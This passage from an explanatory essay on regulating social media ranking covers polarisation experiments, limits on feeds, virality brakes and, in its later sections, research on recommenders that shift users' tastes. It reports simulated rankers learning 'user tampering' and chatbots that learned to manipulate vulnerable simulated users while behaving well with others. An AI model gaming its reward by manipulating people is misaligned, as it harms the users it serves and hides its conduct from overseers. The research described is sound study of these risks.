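Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly as much as American polarisation has grown every two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose slightly. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

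The average effect on polarisation was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. A chance result seems less likely than that here, because the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a drop of 2.1 points.

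The results are weaker evidence for bridging in particular. Despite their names, the two Uprank Bridging rankers evaluated the wording of posts, not whether opposing groups approved of them. Diverse Approval came closest to the minimum rule, but it used a language model's estimate of approval instead of real approval, and it had no significant effect of its own. The experiment was also too small to distinguish the rankers from one another, so it can't establish that the two with significant effects worked better than the others.

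Average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other party may be depressing, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. A feed with a more varied mix of moderate and extreme posts did better in the Bluesky experiment around the same election. Northwestern University reports that it showed people less contentious material and kept the experience positive.

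The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect of changing every feed could be larger. Of the people who installed it, 45% removed it within a week or never completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final one. Participants leaned Democratic. The people whose posts they saw were still writing for the platforms' normal rankers, and Stray and colleagues expect that people would behave better when posting if a whole platform adopted one of these designs.

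### How creators would respond

Authors might also learn to exploit the new target. After Facebook's 2018 change, BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complained in an email, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, of "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook was counting comments, and quarrels produced them. Every target in this section relies on a measure that somebody could try to manipulate.

Random surveys are harder to manipulate than comments, because creators can ask followers to comment but can't choose which of them will see a survey. Predictions of survey answers are easier to manipulate than the surveys themselves, because they rely on features of the post and its audience that creators can copy. If videos with calm narration and a lesson at the end tend to get good ratings, creators can add both to worthless videos. New survey answers would eventually correct the predictions, provided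 the platform kept collecting them and retraining the model.

Negative feedback is easier to abuse. Facebook's 2021 formula for political posts gave it more weight, which gave organised opponents a reason to hide or report posts they disliked. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users doing this to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by capping how much such signals count.

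A bridging ranker rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so someone can cheat it by running fake accounts that pretend to disagree. An account could rate posts like a typical conservative for a month and then approve a piece of left-wing propaganda. This takes more work than buying likes, but a party or a government could do it. Diverse Approval avoids fake raters because a language model does the rating, but an author with access to a similar model could rewrite a post until it passed.

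### Who chooses the target

At present the company chooses what to ask users, and it can pick a question that gives the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial intervention. They cite former Facebook employees who said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Bakhshi and colleagues preferred a question that matched retention, but to an outsider, asking either question would look like listening to users.

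Letting users choose what a ranker maximises doesn't settle the question either, because rankers also affect people who never open the app. A user may like a hostile feed that harms the people attacked in it. In their 2022 work on human values, Stray and colleagues count creators and non-users among those with a stake in that choice. They also describe one attempt to consult more widely, in which the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil society groups, asked about 40 people from its member organisations to rate possible values for different kinds of recommender. The final list included values that conflict, such as free expression and safety, but didn't assign them weights.

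*Better Feeds* would let platforms choose what their rankers maximise but require them to disclose it. They would have to publish their ranking weights and how they evaluate product teams, and the second requirement may matter as much as the first. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many companies tie employees' targets, and sometimes their bonuses and promotions, to growth in engagement. Engineers with such targets have a reason to look for any permitted signal that brings comments and viewing time back.

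## Limits on what the ranker may show

A limit on the feed itself is harder to get around than a limit on the ranker's data or objective, because it applies whatever data the ranker uses and whatever it maximises. For example, a rule might allow at most 20 hostile posts in every 100. The ranker can still maximise engagement within that limit.

### What a ceiling costs

Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation. Of all the feeds that satisfy the limit, the ranker picks the one with the highest predicted engagement:

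maximise E subject to H ≤ c

Here E is the feed's total predicted engagement, H is the number of hostile posts in it, and c is the ceiling. A floor, such as at least ten news posts, reverses the inequality.

Trying every possible feed would take far too long, so engineers usually turn the limit into a charge. They combine the objective and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L = E − μ(H − c)

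The multiplier μ is the penalty the ranker applies to each hostile post. The software raises μ when the feed contains too many hostile posts and lowers it when the feed is below the limit. If the feed would meet the limit without a penalty, μ falls to zero and the ranking doesn't change. If the rule instead sets a minimum for some kind of post, μ is a bonus for each post of that kind.

Suppose a feed has 100 slots and plenty of hostile posts and family photos to fill them. As in the earlier example, predicted engagement is 0.88 for each hostile post and 0.40 for each family photo.

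| Hostile posts allowed | Total engagement |
|---|---|
| No limit | 100 × 0.88 = 88 |
| 21 | 21 × 0.88 + 79 × 0.40 = 50.08 |
| 20 | 20 × 0.88 + 80 × 0.40 = 49.6 |

Raising the ceiling from 20 to 21 adds 0.48 to the total. This gain in the company's objective from loosening the limit by one unit is called the limit's shadow price. It is also the right value for μ, because a hostile post with a penalty of 0.48 is worth 0.40, the same as a photo. A lower penalty would fill the feed with hostile posts and a higher one would remove them all, so in this simple case the software has to count hostile posts as well as penalize them.

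The shadow price also measures the incentive to cheat, since the company gains another 0.48 for each hostile post it passes off as something else.

In a real feed, the fortieth hostile post is less gripping than the first. Suppose each further hostile post is worth 0.01 less than the one before, while photos stay at 0.40. Without a limit, the ranker would stop at 48 hostile posts, for a total of 51.76. The ceiling of 20 would reduce the total to 47.7, a loss of 8% instead of 44%, and the shadow price would be 0.28. A real platform would have to run an experiment to measure its own loss.

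Companies and researchers have used this method for years, mostly for commercial purposes. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) maximised clicks on a feed while keeping the revenue from sponsored posts above a set level. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) maximised viewing time while keeping up other interactions with the videos. In *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023), each content channel has its own multiplier, which the software updates after every request based on how much of the channel's allotted exposure remains. Calculating the multipliers for every user can be slow, but *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) showed how to predict them from data about the user.

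### How YouTube holds its metrics in place

YouTube already applies limits like these to its recommendations. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, Automated Constraint Targeting. YouTube's ranker has a main objective and several secondary metrics, and Google's engineers built the system to keep the secondary metrics from falling below set levels, which the company calls guardrails. An unrelated change, such as a new prediction model, can push a secondary metric below its guardrail. Engineers used to correct this by adjusting the ranking weights by hand.

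The system looks for the smallest adjustment that restores every guardrail:

minimise ‖W‖² subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary metric i

W is the list of adjustable weights, Sᵢ(W) is the level of metric i when the ranker uses those weights, and εᵢ is the guardrail. The search has four steps.

1. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two candidate videos at random and shows them in prominent positions. Ordinary records would be misleading, because they mostly cover videos that the current ranker already favours.
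2. The software scores each pair with a trial set of weights and counts the video with the higher score as the winner. The average among the winners, for instance the share that viewers liked, estimates what the metric would be if YouTube adopted those weights.
3. It repeats this for a grid of possible weights, discards those that miss a guardrail and keeps the smallest of the rest.
4. It puts the new formula into service, then runs the whole process again, typically every day. Each experimental version of the ranker gets its own weights, so that engineers compare versions that meet the same guardrails.

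Suppose a guardrail requires 30% of the winners to have some property. Weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce 26%, 28%, 31% and 34%. The system would choose 0.2. If a weight of 0 had already produced 31%, it would have left the formula unchanged.

The engineers tested the system with a version of the ranker that they knew would lower one metric, described in the paper only as "a video property". The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic adjustment, which is still more than the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves it. Across 100 past experiments, the estimates from random pairs correlated at 0.82 with the changes YouTube later measured.

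Large platforms can therefore keep a chosen property of their recommendations nearly constant while the rest of the ranker changes. A legislator could ask them to use the same method to stay within a legal limit, though they would have to aim somewhat below it to allow for misses like the 2.25%. YouTube currently chooses the metrics and their levels, and Chang and colleagues justify these choices by the need for consistent feeds, stable incentives for creators and fair comparisons between experiments.

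### A guarantee about unwanted videos

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that can guarantee an upper limit on an average. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applies it to videos that users don't want, using data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The app lets people tap "Do not recommend" or "Report", but it later showed about 8% of the users studied a video they had already flagged.

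The method works on top of any ranker. Each candidate video gets a score, such as the estimated chance that the user won't flag it, and the platform may show only videos above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers take records from n users whose data they kept out of training and work out what share of the recommended videos those users would have flagged at each possible setting. They then choose the lowest threshold for which

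n/(n + 1) × (observed share) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of unwanted videos. The term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin for small samples. If α is 5%, the observed share can be at most 4.9% with 999 users and 4.0% with 99. With 19 users it has to be zero. The expected share of unwanted videos for a new user is then at most α, however poor the ranker is. A poor ranker simply has to discard more videos to get there.

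A strict threshold may leave too few videos to fill the feed. De Toni and colleagues filled the gaps with videos that the person had watched before without flagging. Some people flag a video on second viewing, and when the team ignored this, the share of unwanted videos exceeded the limit. The share stayed within the limit when the team reused only videos that the person had watched for some time instead of skipping at once. Reusing videos makes the feed more repetitive, and a target of zero unwanted videos meant removing or replacing every recommendation.

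The guarantee covers the average user, not each individual. It holds only if new users resemble those in the calibration data and their tastes stay stable. The same threshold applies to everybody, and people who flag a lot influence it disproportionately, so the rest lose more videos than necessary. A separate threshold for each person would require far more feedback than most people give. Even among users who had flagged something, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. The median user watched 4,623 videos in the month, so flagging below that rate would mean at most four flags.

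The method also relies on users to identify what is unwanted. A teenager with an eating disorder who welcomes dieting videos won't flag them, so a feed full of them would satisfy the guarantee.

### Average and worst-case exposure

YouTube's guardrails and the conformal guarantee both control averages, and an average can be acceptable even when the results are bad for the people a rule is meant to protect. In Meta's study of Instagram, the most dissatisfied teenagers saw about three times as much content focused on bodies or disordered eating as the others did. Such content averaged about 4.7% of posts across the whole group, so Instagram would have met a 5% limit on the average without changing anything.

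A ranker that maximises engagement under an average limit can make the concentration of hostile posts worse. Suppose five users have 100 slots each, and the rule allows an average of 20 hostile posts per user, or 100 in total. A photo is worth 0.40 in engagement for every user. A hostile post is worth 0.88 for one user and 0.70 for the other four. The ranker gets the most engagement by showing all 100 hostile posts to the user who responds to them most.

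| Rule | Hostile posts in the keenest user's feed | Hostile posts in each other feed | Total engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 368 |
| Average of 20 per user | 100 | 0 | 248 |
| At most 20 for each user | 20 | 20 | 233.6 |

The average rule does not protect the user most drawn to hostile material. A ceiling for each user does, but it reduces engagement by another 14.4 points, so a company that could choose would prefer the average rule. A legislator could also limit the extremes, for instance by allowing no more than one user in a hundred to see over 30 hostile posts per 100. That would allow for some software errors without letting the platform leave a fifth of its users unprotected.

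### Caps on repetition and floors on variety

A cap on repetition limits the worst case for any one person's feed. YouTube has one for teenagers, and TikTok spaces out similar videos. The effect of a cap depends on what it counts. A rule against more than two dieting videos in a row would still allow 67 in a feed of 100, as long as something else appeared after every second one. A limit of ten in every 100 is much stricter, but a teenager who watches 500 videos in a day could still see 50 dieting videos. A limit of ten a day would hold however many videos the teenager watched.

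The right cap depends on whether the harm comes from an unbroken run, a high share or the total. Meta's study measured only the share, so it can't show which of these matters. A legislator who wrote a number into law now would largely be guessing. Starting with a range and requiring platforms to compare different caps would make more sense.

A floor on variety guarantees a minimum amount of some kind of content, such as local news or posts from outside a person's usual topics. The floor needs to account for position. If 20 of 100 posts have to be news and the ranker puts them all at the bottom, someone who stops after 30 posts will see none of them. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* deals with this by giving less credit for exposure in lower slots, and it tested such limits on films and news articles from different topic areas.

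Another weakness of floors is that they make the platform show people things it doesn't expect them to engage with. The Add News ranker in Stray and colleagues' experiment, which worked much like a floor, reduced polarisation but made users' experience slightly worse.

### Brakes on fast-spreading posts

Caps and floors apply to one person's feed, whereas a brake applies to one post across the whole platform. The argument for brakes is that some posts draw far more engagement than others. Goldstein and colleagues studied posts that disappeared from Facebook before the Capitol riot and estimated that removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary post.

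Suppose a post has 100 views and the count doubles every hour. A moderator who reviews it after ten hours will find 102,400 views. If a limit on the ranker slows the doubling to once every two hours, the moderator will find 3,200.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* sets out a limit modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. When interactions with a post multiply very fast, the platform limits its amplification until a human reviewer either removes the post or lifts the limit. Speed alone triggers the limit, so no classifier has to judge the post at the start, but deciding whether to lift it is ordinary moderation.

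In other versions, the trigger depends on content. A 2020 proposal by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, would have suspended amplification of trending coronavirus posts that displayed "reliable misinformation markers", according to New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*. Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation* reported that year that Facebook was piloting something similar. In June 2025, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, proposed that platforms should not recommend posts that show signs of being illegal until someone has reviewed them. Changes to its codes reached Parliament in November 2026 and include a recommendation to take illegal content out of children's recommended feeds, according to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026).

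Pausing the spread of posts until a human approves them creates a review queue. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated a rule that paused a post's spread at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approved it. A limit of 100 led to a lasting fall in engagement with anti-vaccine content, while limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. But moderators would have to review every post that reached 100 engagements, which the paper described as impractical at scale.

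The Integrity Institute's *flatten virality curves* slows the growth of every post, which avoids the queue because no post has to be released by hand. A popular post could still reach an enormous audience, but it would take longer. The platform would have more time to find harmful posts, and authors would get attention over days instead of hours.

Slowing the spread of all posts equally doesn't by itself improve what people see. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, simulated the related measure of making posts harder to share. In their preliminary results, this alone reduced the number of posts without raising their quality, but quality rose considerably when the measure also taught users the platform's standards. *The case against efficiency* (2026) presents a more hopeful view, in which slower interactions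 could reduce polarisation and toxic content without censorship. Most of the benefit of slowing all posts depends on what moderators, fact-checkers or users do with the extra time. A platform might want to exempt flood warnings and breaking news, but someone would then have to decide which accounts deserve an exemption.

### Less partisan hostility on X

An experiment on X by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, provides evidence that a limit on hostile posts would change attitudes. Without X's help, the researchers used a browser extension to intercept the "For You" feed and reorder it within seconds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the first version of the paper, gives the details.

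The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans in the US who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

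The researchers ran two parallel trials, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The table shows the effects on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
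|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Every effect in the table is statistically significant, and the effects on warmth did not differ detectably between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the rise in American polarisation. But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the 2.11 points. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

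Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment suggests that such effects can persist while the feed remains altered. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford contrasts this with one-off measures such as watching an advert, which reduce polarisation by 5.4 points on average, though the effect wears off.

Engagement did not change significantly. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts and reposted 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group, although a larger study might detect a small loss. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose almost no engagement, and the shadow price of a ceiling on hostility would be close to zero.

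The extension lowered posts based on their content, so the experiment tested demotion (the mixed case) rather than a numerical ceiling. The researchers deleted nothing, partly because they were wary of censorship concerns, one of them, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. The extension pushed down an average of 85 posts per user per day, but the median was only 22, so a minority of feeds contained a great many hostile posts. A daily ceiling of about 20 would have been milder, changing little for half of the participants while still cutting most of the hostile posts from the feeds that had the most.

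### Limits that need labels

The main objection to limits on what a ranker may show is that they bring back the disputes over classification that make moderation difficult. A cap on hostile posts, for example, requires somebody to decide which posts are hostile. Two of the eight attitudes in the X experiment were support for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A candidate's supporters would be unlikely to accept a language model's classification of that candidate as undemocratic. The model's labels matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters' labels matched one another. This shows that the model applied the researchers' definition consistently, but not that the definition is a fair basis for law.

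Labeling mistakes do less damage under a cap than under removal. If software mislabels a cooking video as a dieting video, and the cap is ten dieting videos in 100, the video can still appear in the feed of anyone who hasn't reached the cap, which will be most people. But a cap is hard on an author whose posts all get the label, such as a former patient who makes videos about recovering from an eating disorder. The people who most need those videos are also the most likely to have reached the cap.

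A cap becomes weaker as the software misses more posts. If the software recognises 80% of dieting videos, a cap of ten labelled videos lets through about 12.5 dieting videos, which is tolerable. With screening tools as weak as those in Meta's study of teenagers, a feed of only sensitive posts would contain one or two labelled posts in every 100, and the cap would never take effect. Current language models could recognise many more of these posts, but a cap would also give authors a reason to disguise them.

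Several limits avoid the problem because they rely on things that software can count or measure without interpreting a post.

| Limit | What the software has to know | Judgement about content |
|---|---|---|
| At most three posts per author in 100 | Who posted it | None |
| Slower growth for every post | How fast it is spreading | None |
| A gap between similar posts | How alike two posts are | No named topics, but a model decides what is similar |
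| Ceiling on videos that users flag | Past flags | Made by users |
| At most ten dieting videos in 100 | The topic | Whether a video is about dieting |
| Minimum share of credible news | The source | Which sources are credible |
| At most 20 hostile posts in 100 | The meaning and tone | Whether a post is hostile |

A rule that spaces out similar posts could achieve much of what a topic cap would. In systems like X's, posts about the same subject tend to have similar lists of numbers, so the rule could require a minimum distance between the lists for posts in each stretch of the feed. Nobody would need to list harmful topics, and the rule would cover a new kind of harmful video as soon as it became repetitive. However, the rule would also break up a run of chess lessons, which would annoy chess players without protecting anyone.

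The Bluesky experiment tested a limit that doesn't depend on the content of individual posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the more varied feed reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies too much, which tend to belong to politically extreme users. It didn't screen out controversial posts or select for a range of political views. Such a rule is easier to defend as neutral than a ceiling on hostility, but it also reduces the reach of an extreme account's harmless posts, and it doesn't limit a vicious post from someone who rarely writes one.

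Legislators therefore have to choose between precise limits that people will dispute and neutral ones that also affect harmless posts. People can mostly agree on whether a video is about dieting, and a mislabelled video loses only a few views, so it is defensible to label these videos and cap how many teenagers are shown. Labels for political speech are far more contentious and the government has a stake in them, which favours neutral limits on speed, repetition and the number of posts per author.

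## Limits on shaping users' preferences

A cap on dieting videos limits what a teenager sees, but not how the feed changes what the teenager will want to see later. AI safety researchers worry that a ranker can raise the score it was designed to maximize by changing its users as well as by serving them. The risk is greatest with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and note that Facebook and other major platforms had already begun to use reinforcement learning.

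Suppose the posts a user usually sees get 0.5 in engagement per period. Another kind of post, say angry political commentary, gets 0.4 at first but shifts the user's tastes so that it gets 0.8 in the next period. A ranker that maximises engagement over one period shows the usual posts, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. If it maximises the total over two periods, it shows the angry posts, because they get 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the usual posts get 1.0.

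The second ranker can change the user without anyone programming it to, even if its formula doesn't mention the user's tastes. The user may also be happy with the feed by the end, unlike in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, where part of the user regrets the session.

### Simulated rankers that change their users

The evidence that a ranker can learn this strategy comes from simulations. In one by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a ranker makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, an effect that some research on real social media users has found.

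The ranker learned to work in three stages. For most of the first quarter of the session, it tested left-wing users' tastes with centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, after they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked because it could not change their tastes.

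Thirty left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing posts raised that user's click rate on left-wing posts to 60%, the ranker would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 13.2 from the other 22, or 14 in total. (The 60% is hypothetical.)

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a ranker tampers if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect tastes. They also tried a simple ranker that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful one. It earned about as many clicks as the trained ranker, so tampering gained little, yet repeated training kept producing rankers that tampered. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because the random picks include some posts from the opposing side and so also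 polarise users by accident.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news site whose ranker was trained to predict which article each visitor would click on. The ranker could become more accurate by getting better at predicting or by making the visitors more predictable. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training, which ran 20 rankers side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

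In both simulations, the researchers built in the effect that the ranker exploited. The results are good evidence that a ranker trained with ordinary methods will exploit such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

### Short horizons

The simplest limit is to have a ranker count only rewards from the next recommendation or session. In the two-period example, this is enough to keep the usual posts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain that this often helps because a ranker can't learn a plan that takes longer than its horizon, and a short horizon may end before changing a user's preferences produces a net gain in reward.

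But a short horizon also leaves out the long-term harms of a recommendation. Suppose clickbait earns the platform 0.6 now but makes the user trust the feed less, so the platform earns only 0.3 in the next period.

| Posts shown | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual posts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Posts that change tastes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Clickbait | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

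The one-period ranker now shows clickbait and the two-period ranker still shows the posts that change tastes, so neither shows the usual posts. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A short horizon is also harder to enforce than it looks. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and simple learners didn't. When they added a second layer of training, which kept the learners that happened to do well over time, many learners began to cooperate, although each still counted only the current round.

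Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a ranker for weeks and keep the one that brings back the most users. If one version shifts users' tastes in a way that brings more of them back, the platform will tend to keep it, even if every version optimizes only for the current session. A rule limiting how far ahead rankers optimize would therefore have to cover how the company chooses between them as well as how it trains them. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but failed on the simulated news site.

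Research on recommenders is mostly moving towards optimising over longer periods. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) treats maximising the sum of rewards over time as a remedy for rankers that exploit passing impulses. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to choose categories and reinforcement learning to pick items within them, and tests the combination in a simulator built from past user data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also proposes optimising for long-term user value. Replacing engagement with satisfaction doesn't remove the incentive to shape preferences. The arithmetic of the two-period example is the same if the numbers are survey ratings, so a ranker could still do better by making people easier to satisfy.

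### Penalising a predicted change in tastes

A second approach still optimizes over a long horizon but penalizes the system for changing users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model estimates each person's tastes and predicts how they would develop under a new ranker, before the company tries it on anyone. It also predicts how they would develop under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural change.

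The new ranker then gets credit for how well its recommendations suit the tastes it produces, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed naturally. With only the first two, the formula is

score = engagement + ν × engagement the same posts would get with the original tastes

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-period example, the usual posts score 1.0 + ν. The other posts score 1.2 + 0.8ν, because the original user would have given them only 0.4 in each period. The usual posts win only if ν is above 1, so a rule that required a penalty without setting its size could leave the ranking unchanged.

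Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, giving the three kinds of credit equal weight.

| Recommendations judged by | One-step ranker | Long-horizon ranker | Long-horizon ranker with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes the ranker produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after natural change | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got the most engagement by shifting users to tastes that made them more predictable. Users with their original tastes would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30%, but that was still only about 8% less than the one-step ranker got, which is a fairer comparison for a platform that doesn't yet plan far ahead.

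These figures are based on perfect knowledge of the users' tastes. When the researchers used their model's predictions instead, the penalty still worked, but the model overestimated the unpenalised ranker's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could honestly report such an estimate and badly understate how much its ranker changes people. The simulation also gave the ranker a clear incentive to change tastes, which real platforms may not always do.

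### Removing the incentive

A penalty gives the ranker an incentive to hold people's tastes near a chosen baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove any incentive to influence tastes, in either direction. A recommendation can raise future engagement along several paths, such as building loyalty through good service or changing what the user likes. A path-specific objective counts the gains from loyalty but not those from changed tastes.

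To do this, the software calculates future rewards as if the user's tastes had developed under some default, regardless of what the ranker actually shows. In the two-period example, it would value the second period's angry posts at 0.4 instead of 0.8. The angry posts would then total 0.8 over both periods, less than the 1.0 for the usual posts.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary robot pushes the person into a river. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, because it plans as if the person will stay put. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A ranker with this kind of objective would likewise adapt to a user who became interested in politics after an election, but would have no incentive to create that interest.

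The method has two serious weaknesses. First, beyond a single step, experiments on users can't isolate the gain from changed tastes, so the company has to estimate it with a simulator and further assumptions. Second, removing the incentive to change users' tastes doesn't prevent the change. When Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' news site, users' interests drifted less and accuracy barely fell, but some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. If the posts a person finds most interesting today also happen to radicalise them, a ranker with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, and acknowledge that this is hard to prove.

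### Evidence from deployed systems

Real rankers do change people's opinions. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 40.9% of the people who switched to the ranked feed ended up with a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But X's ranker could have had this effect just by showing posts that people were likely to engage with that day, without any incentive to change their opinions.

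A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows how hard it is to tell whether users have developed a new taste or the ranker has only just detected an existing one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which celebrities urged people who were watching between 1 and 5 a.m. to go to bed. Among users whose feeds promoted the videos, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

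Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the ranker then showed these users more celebrity content. On this reading, the users already had these tastes. A preference-shift penalty that used the pre-campaign feed as its baseline might still count the increase as a change the ranker had caused. Either way, the campaign wasn't a case of tampering, since the platform had meant to reduce use.

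There is less evidence on generative recommenders, which are built like language models. They represent each item as a series of codes and produce the codes for the next recommendation one by one. Companies already use them at scale, but *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found little research on their long-term effects. The study simulated up to 20,000 shoppers, each played by a language model, over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining. Generative recommenders generally narrowed the range of products shown to shoppers less than two older systems did, and larger models kept more variety. Because the study measured product variety, it doesn't show whether generative recommenders would change anyone's opinions on a social network.

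Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to maximise approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved appropriately with the rest. If a recommender did the same, a limit on the average change in users' tastes would miss most of the harm.

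None of these studies found a deployed ranker that had learned to change its users' preferences to increase engagement. Detecting one would require evidence of why the ranker makes its recommendations, as well as evidence of their effects.

### Which changes are legitimate

People's tastes change all the time, often for the better, and a feed that introduces someone to astronomy changes that person's tastes too. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first video is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, so a ranker that adds up his reactions as they occur reaches a positive total with the third video. The numbers could be identical if the videos were about opera, and many people would approve of that change, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes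 are legitimate.

Any formal limit therefore has to specify whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight approaches to this and found flaws in all of them. Five of these approaches show the main difficulties.

| Tastes used to judge the feed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
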